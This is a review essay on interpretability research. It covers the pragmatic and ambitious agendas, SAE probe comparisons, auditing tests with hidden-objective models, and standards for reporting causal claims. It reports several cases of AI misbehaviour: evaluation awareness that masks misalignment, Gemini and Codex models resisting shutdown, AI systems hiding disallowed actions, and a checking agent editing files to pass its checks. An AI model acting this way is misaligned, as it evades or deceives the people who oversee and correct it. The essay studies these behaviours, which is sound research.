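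*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers with different purposes can ask different questions about a network and reach different but legitimate explanations. In this view, once they have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation they will accept and the measure of error, the network determines which explanations fit best. If several fit equally well, the paper recommends keeping them all until a new question can distinguish them.

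## Should practical usefulness be the measure of success?

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether explaining a network well matters more than being useful in practice. An explanation can fit a network well and have no practical use, and a tool can be useful even if nobody fully understands why it works. On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would judge its work by results on practical tasks. Four days later, a researcher at OpenAI published a defence of the older goal.

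### The pragmatic position

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, start from the aim of making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. AGI is a hypothetical AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Researchers can't study such systems yet, so the team picks a stepping-stone goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently when someone tests them. It then picks a proxy task, an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would change a researcher's mind about how close the goal is.

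Their main example is a pre-release audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented being evaluated. Subtracting it while the model ran raised the rate to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues note that if the direction also carried concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they don't think this happened.

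They also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first, including methods that ignore the model's internals. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they didn't investigate further. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resist shutdown under the same instruction, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

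Nanda and colleagues want to apply the same standard to research meant to produce understanding. A researcher might show that an SAE latent affects the output and activates on passages that seem to be about evaluation. Nanda and colleagues consider this weaker evidence than showing that a steering vector made from evaluation prompts increases blackmail, because the steering result doesn't depend on any interpretability concept. They would also judge ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with tasks.

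### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

The team's experience with SAEs did much to persuade it. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and found designs that reconstructed activations better at a given sparsity, but nobody could say how reducing the error without eliminating it changed what SAEs could do.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the same team, then tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They expected that a probe using only a few SAE latents would not rely on accidental patterns in the training data, and so would work better than an ordinary linear probe on new kinds of prompt.

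To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks (text designed to get past a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They made other requests harmless but kept the alarming words, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. The 4,046 training prompts and 3,850 final test prompts came from different datasets, with different jailbreaks and harmless versions.

The linear probe, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A probe on the best single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on unseen prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

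The SAE had also lost some of the relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, the probe's score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the datasets. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this pattern and others like it before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

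This result is strong evidence that these SAEs were the wrong tool for this task, but weaker evidence about SAEs in general. Smith and colleagues are no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should win, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. It also isn't evidence against using model internals, because a linear probe reads activations too.

Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that SAE probes sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but they couldn't find a way of adding SAE probes to a set of those methods that consistently improved results. They also didn't need an SAE to find accidental patterns in datasets. On AxBench, prompting steered models far better than SAEs did.

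Google DeepMind's team stopped giving SAE research priority after these results. It still recommends SAEs for finding things nobody thought to look for, but recommends building a labelled dataset when researchers already know what they are looking for.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components and explain how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team changed its priorities substantially over the past year. It now focuses on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within six to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think and generalise.

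One of his reasons is that reading what a model writes may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the growing need to investigate incidents after they happen. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

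The two teams' reasons differ. In 2025, Nanda and colleagues were impressed by how much they could learn from the chain of thought alone. Lindsey's team is turning to practical work partly because it expects reading the chain of thought to work less well in the future, which would make tools that read activations more valuable.

### Auditing tests

In an auditing test, researchers give a model a hidden objective and ask others to find it, so the right answer is known. Nanda and colleagues regard this as a proxy task that really tests understanding.

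In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers during training. They then asked four teams, who knew nothing about this, to investigate the model. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered what it had been trained to do. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not discover it.

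The result doesn't show how much access to internals helped, because the fourth team lacked both that access and the training data. A small fraction of that data openly described the behaviour, and Nanda and colleagues object that some of the successful solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search" for those documents.

Human teams can't repeat a test once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the investigator to compare many tools on many models. It includes 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests.

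Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method taught the models to imitate answers that did not reveal the behaviour, and the stronger one also penalised confessions.

The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With 16 runs for each model and tool, the overall success rates included:

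| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. Prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. None of the three best tools reads activations.

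Five other tools used the models' internals: SAEs, two kinds of steering, a method that decodes a middle layer's activations into tokens, and a language model trained to describe activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the same training, they made almost no difference. After the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained ones.

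Even the gain on the easiest models may be partly due to tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the models, all with the weaker training. Their main example of SAEs helping is one of these 12, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified its behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAEs. It succeeded in 15 with either text completion or prefilling, when a helper model wrote the prompts.

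These scores depend on both the quality of the tool and how well the agent uses it. For the model that cheats on programming tests, one SAE latent gave a useful clue, the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about coding and missed the cheating. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might get more from the same evidence.

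### The ambitious position

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal opinion piece by an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. It compares most current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Full understanding would be like using a proper debugger, which quickly exposes assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. Full understanding would matter most when rival explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might for a model that is hiding its goals.

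The author agrees that research needs objective feedback, but thinks ambitious work already has it. Researchers can replace a unit's real activations with ones predicted from its description, or apply causal scrubbing to a circuit, and measure how much performance the model loses. Every current method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers use weaker versions and gradually tighten them.

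The main evidence of progress is OpenAI's work on models with few connections. Its circuits use about half a dozen attention channels and neurons to explain behaviours roughly as complex as indirect object identification (IOI), whose circuit needs 26 whole attention heads. They also pass a stricter ablation test, which uses averages over all the pretraining text rather than over the task's own prompts. But the author only guesses that the approach could extend to ordinary models.

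Nanda and colleagues doubted that full understanding is within reach because SAEs leave a large error that shows no sign of disappearing, backup components make interventions hard to interpret, and models increasingly work through long reasoning and tool use. Later work on neurons partly addresses the first problem, since neurons leave no reconstruction error. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1 were easily interpretable, but that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changes to the model's size or training data. This doesn't solve the problem of backup components or explain long chains of reasoning.

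One reader who replied to the OpenAI post questions the goal because a model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could change the answer. If the goal is only a more reliable answer, the reader sees little difference between ambitious and pragmatic work.

### Three objections to judging by usefulness

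A tool can work even when the explanation of why it works is wrong. For example, Makelov and colleagues changed GPT-2's output partly through a dormant pathway. Smith and colleagues concede that researchers might succeed on a task "for quite different reasons" than they thought. Nanda and colleagues reply that methods based on internals can also mislead, and that rigour comes from trying to prove a hypothesis wrong with several kinds of evidence. They also count a successful prediction as a proxy task. A researcher who claims to know why a model deceives, for instance, should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. Testing predictions makes lucky success less likely, but a wrong explanation can still lead to correct predictions, as the coset account of group multiplication did.

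Researchers can also become good at a proxy task without getting closer to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. AuditBench may have a similar weakness. Text completion with a helper found the hidden behaviour in over 80% of runs on document-trained models, probably because those models had learned about the behaviour from ordinary text. A model that developed a bad goal during normal training might have no such text to reproduce. Pragmatists propose to keep looking for ways a proxy could fail and to replace it when it does.

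A reader who supports ambitious work raises a harder version of this problem. If developers use an interpretability tool to decide which models to keep, they may select models whose bad behaviour the tool can't detect. The reader expects deeper understanding to be more robust to this, but this is untested.

The third objection is that a tool that works today may fail on later models. The OpenAI author argues that researchers who know why a method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working. The decline in readable reasoning that Lindsey describes is an example of a useful method becoming less reliable. However, his team responded by working more on monitoring activations and did not return to full reverse-engineering as its main aim. Nanda and colleagues expect the first truly dangerous systems to resemble current ones. They also think it is hard to know which basic science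 will transfer, and worry that studies of toy models or GPT-2 small will find quirks that don't generalise. The Alignment Research Center's work on AlgZoo is based on the opposite view.

Some critics add that nobody can plan a breakthrough. A reader of the pragmatic post doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives smaller examples from AI, such as the discovery of induction heads, which it credits with improving state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights and want part of the field to continue it, but they argue that too many researchers currently choose it.

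### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Some of the dispute is about aims. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years and give extra weight to the next two to five, because they think AGI could arrive that soon. Someone who mainly wants a scientific theory of neural networks could accept all their results and still study small models. Evidence about when AGI will arrive could change how urgent practical work seems, but it can't establish how much scientific understanding is worth for its own sake.

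The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about how to divide the field's effort. Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering "one bet among several", and the reader who doubts that full understanding is possible still wants most of the ambitious research to continue.

Other disagreements are about facts. Comparisons with simple methods have shown that current SAEs add little when researchers know what they are looking for. It is less clear whether SAEs are better than other methods at finding the unexpected, and AuditBench gives only modest evidence that they are. Researchers could test whether tools carry over to later models by choosing a tool's settings on one generation of models and using the same settings on the next.

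A similar test could check the ambitious side's central claim, that knowing the mechanism helps people predict failures. Two teams could receive the same model and monitoring tool, but only one would also get a detailed explanation of how the tool works inside the model. Both would predict where the tool will fail after further training. If the explanation is as valuable as its supporters expect, the team that has it should make better predictions.

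## What should a study report so that others can compare its result?

Researchers can compare two results only if they know the methods behind each. Miller and colleagues found that no two of seven circuit studies had made the same choices about ablation, so a reader needs much more than a figure such as "87% faithful" to compare them. In 2026, several papers proposed what studies should report and how others could check it.

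### Five dimensions to measure

Barez and colleagues want every study to report on five dimensions. Many of their metrics use the intervention effect, which is the model's score on a behaviour minus its score after researchers replace the activations of the chosen components. They give several metrics for each dimension, including these:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a metric |
|---|---|---|
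| Attribution faithfulness | Do a method's importance scores match the components' real effects? | Correlation between the two across prompts |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the components account for? | Share of prompts on which the effect reaches a set minimum |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Average similarity between results from different random seeds |
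| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific? | Specificity: effect on the target behaviour / summed effects on the target and control behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | How much more accurately people predict the model's behaviour with the explanation than without it |

Suppose ablating some heads changes the score by 3 on IOI and by 0.5 on each of two control tasks. The specificity is 3 / (3 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.75. With ten such control tasks, it would be 3 / (3 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 0.38, so a specificity score means little unless the study names its control tasks.

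Some familiar terms also change meaning. The IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness would count here as "sufficiency", a part of causal validity, because it is the circuit's score divided by the full model's. A circuit can be "complete" while leaving components out, because the metric in the table would give a single head a perfect score if ablating it had a large enough effect on every prompt.

Barez and colleagues also ask researchers to define success in advance, compare their method with baselines such as random directions and single neurons, and report failures. They concede that other metrics may suit some studies better, that the thresholds may have no theoretical basis, and that a method's results can depend on the task. Measuring all five dimensions may require too many resources in large studies, and the tests with people are slow, expensive and subjective.

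### Assumptions behind a causal claim

Good scores can still leave several explanations standing. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, therefore ask authors to state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For activation patching, they list three:

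- The chosen components include every pathway that produces the behaviour.
- Patching does not activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
- The metric captures the behaviour the claim is about.

Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway in GPT-2 shows how the second can fail even when a patch changes the output as predicted.

Lin and Liu borrow the idea from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect say what must be true for their data to support it. They want authors to do five things:

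1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe each one.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

One coder examined ten hand-picked papers to see how often they stated their identification assumptions. None had a section on these assumptions, six discussed them partly and four did not state them. Five papers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly separated measures from assumptions.

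Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no such section. The number of papers that used a measure in place of assumptions was 19 under a strict rule for settling the coders' disagreements and 26 under a permissive one. The coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

The second audit adds little evidence that these sections are missing, because the coders read only basic details such as the title and venue, and abstracts, which have no room for a numbered section. The first audit searched the main texts, but it was small, and Lin and Liu don't present it as an estimate for the whole field. Lin and Liu also unfairly criticise the IOI study for not engaging with a concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later.

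### Claims that match the evidence

Joshi and colleagues focus on wording. They sort evidence into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Association.** A probe can show that refusal is readable from a layer's activations.
- **Intervention.** Patching can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
- **Counterfactual.** A claim at this level concerns one particular case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt that had jailbroken it.

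Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues also reserve the top level for claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique, so a patching result alone does not justify calling a circuit "*the* refusal circuit".

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that the wording of 53.5% could suggest more than the method had shown. Without the cases that rested only on conventional phrases, the share was 47%. According to the study, this doesn't make the underlying findings unreliable.

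The exact share is uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original labelling with some human checks, and when seven language models repeated it, the share ranged from 34% to 66%. The labelling rules also conflict with Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors. In the rules, "encodes" is a counterfactual claim, but in the checklist "X encodes Y" is an example of an association, so an author could follow the checklist and still be counted as overclaiming.

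Authors should state the exact quantity they measured, the level of their evidence and the level of their claim. If the claim is at a higher level than the evidence, they have to strengthen the method or weaken the wording. They should also list the alternatives they have not ruled out, the settings they varied and the cases to which the result applies.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three standards for a study's claims. A claim should be falsifiable (some result could prove it wrong), reproducible (other runs and slightly different conditions give the same mechanism) and predictive (researchers can use it to predict what will happen in new cases).

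For example, a neuron might make a translation model choose the masculine "el doctor" in Spanish. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a male teacher would distinguish the two, because the neuron should activate on it only if it represents "male".

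Lee and colleagues used their own judgement, not a test, to rate four families of methods on falsifiability, prediction and reproducibility. None meets all three standards. SAEs get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction but fail on reproducibility. Probing does best, with a pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two.

### What the proposals have in common

For circuits, Sheng and Fu give the most concrete list. They ask authors to state:

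- which kind of circuit they report;
- the extraction rule and the pruning threshold;
- how they scored the parts and broke ties;
- the random baseline;
- whether the two computations that determine a head's attention (its query and key) form one node or two;
- the level at which they compare circuits, such as heads or connections;
- any control experiments that limit the interpretation.

A study should report its rule for ties, because changing that rule removed almost all the overlap between attention heads in one comparison of two networks.

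Under all five proposals, a study should state a precise claim and what might undermine it. It should also give evidence that the result holds in other tests or settings, although Lin and Liu accept a sensitivity analysis as one option among several. Only Barez and colleagues and Sheng and Fu list a baseline as a separate item. Every study should still report one, because comparisons with random circuits and untrained networks have shown that several scores were less impressive than they looked alone.

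The main difference is over how far measurement can go. Barez and colleagues treat high scores on all five dimensions as the mark of a strong method, while Lin and Liu argue that no score can replace a statement of assumptions. A study can satisfy both by reporting the scores and then saying what they take for granted. For the IOI circuit, such a report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
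| Claim | On IOI prompts, 26 attention heads produce most of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, by discarding the repeated name |
| Level of evidence | Intervention (ablation and path patching) |
| Scope | Prompts from 15 English templates, with the MLPs left in place |
| Test | Replace the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names |
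| Score | 87% of the full model's mean logit difference of 3.56, averaging before dividing |
| Baseline | In Shi and colleagues' test, more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges |
| Sensitivity | Miller and colleagues got higher scores by ablating edges instead of heads, and tended to get lower ones by resampling |
| Prediction | Repeating the right name should cause errors, and it raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4% |
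| Assumptions | No important head is missing, the replacement values do not distort the circuit, and the logit difference captures the task |
| Known problems | Backup heads mask the effect of removing the Name Mover Heads, and Shi and colleagues could remove a fifth of the edges with little effect |
| Not measured | Whether the explanation helps other people predict the model's behaviour |

The baseline, the sensitivity results and one of the known problems come from papers published two years after the original paper, so it could not have included them.

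### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could attach such later results to the original claim. The dispute over group multiplication was one of their reasons. Researchers could post replications, negative results, criticisms and unfinished experiments at any time. Much of this already exists in forum comments and chat servers, but it is scattered and easily lost. For instance, a researcher reported in a forum comment that the IOI circuit did worse under causal scrubbing than its original faithfulness score suggested.

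The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. Users would debate guidelines on public pages and revise them as evidence came in. Contributors would have a public record of their reviews, which could give them a career reason to do work that seldom leads to a paper.

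Lan and colleagues have not yet tested the platform with users, and it would need many active ones. They ran a small automated check in which a language model compared a simplified written account of an IOI circuit with a list of criteria. The account met most of them but lacked evidence that the result held across several random starts or under different ways of breaking ties. Such a check can find missing evidence but can't establish whether the reported evidence is real.

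### Checking a study by running it

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that runs a study's code. The agent checks whether the conclusions follow from the results, tries to repeat the experiments without seeing the final report, and tests whether the findings hold for new models or data.

The team applied it to 30 research outputs of three types:

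- **Replications.** An AI research agent tried to reproduce ten known results, including IOI.
- **Open questions.** The same kind of agent investigated ten new questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.
- **Human research.** The last ten were code repositories from research by people.

More than 90% of the outputs had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, which covers whether the plan, code, results and conclusions agree. These figures are weak evidence of how many published findings are wrong, because AI agents produced two thirds of the outputs and an output counted as failing if it failed a single item. Some failures were also coding errors that the research agent had corrected a few lines later.

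The individual failures are more informative, and someone who read only the papers would have missed most of them. In the IOI replication, the research agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. In another replication, a reported correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 because the original code had an undisclosed restriction to the first 20 examples. One human-written repository lacked the code for two of the paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

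Three human experts reviewed the same outputs with the same checklists, one expert per output, and found 87 failures. The agent caught 67 of those and reported 51 more. It agreed with the experts on over 80% of items, but versions that could not see or run the code agreed on only about 45%. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per output, while the agent usually took less than half an hour for AI-generated work and about an hour for human-written repositories.

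This is good evidence that running code exposes problems that reading it misses, but the count of 51 is less certain. The experts had also written the paper, and no second person reviewed each output. Some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. In early runs, the agent also sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, so the team restricted its access.

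### False rigour and premature standards

One objection to all these proposals is that researchers will learn to satisfy a checklist without doing better work. Lan and colleagues themselves warn of a "false sense of rigor". Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail. Bai and colleagues found that yes/no items force a verdict even when the evidence is mixed. They also had the impression that their agent found more problems without a checklist, because it was free to look elsewhere.

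The other objection is that the field is too young for standards, which could discourage new methods or soon become outdated. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last. They also argue that waiting would leave more work, and more varied work, to organise later.

This reply works better for disclosure rules than for required scores. If journals had required SAEBench's measures in 2025, researchers would now be reporting two that Chanin recommends abandoning. A rule that authors must state their ablation, data and tie-breaking method would not have gone out of date in the same way, and it takes only a few sentences to follow. Fixed pass marks and compulsory user studies are harder to justify, since none of these papers tests whether studies that follow its recommendations are easier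 to reproduce.
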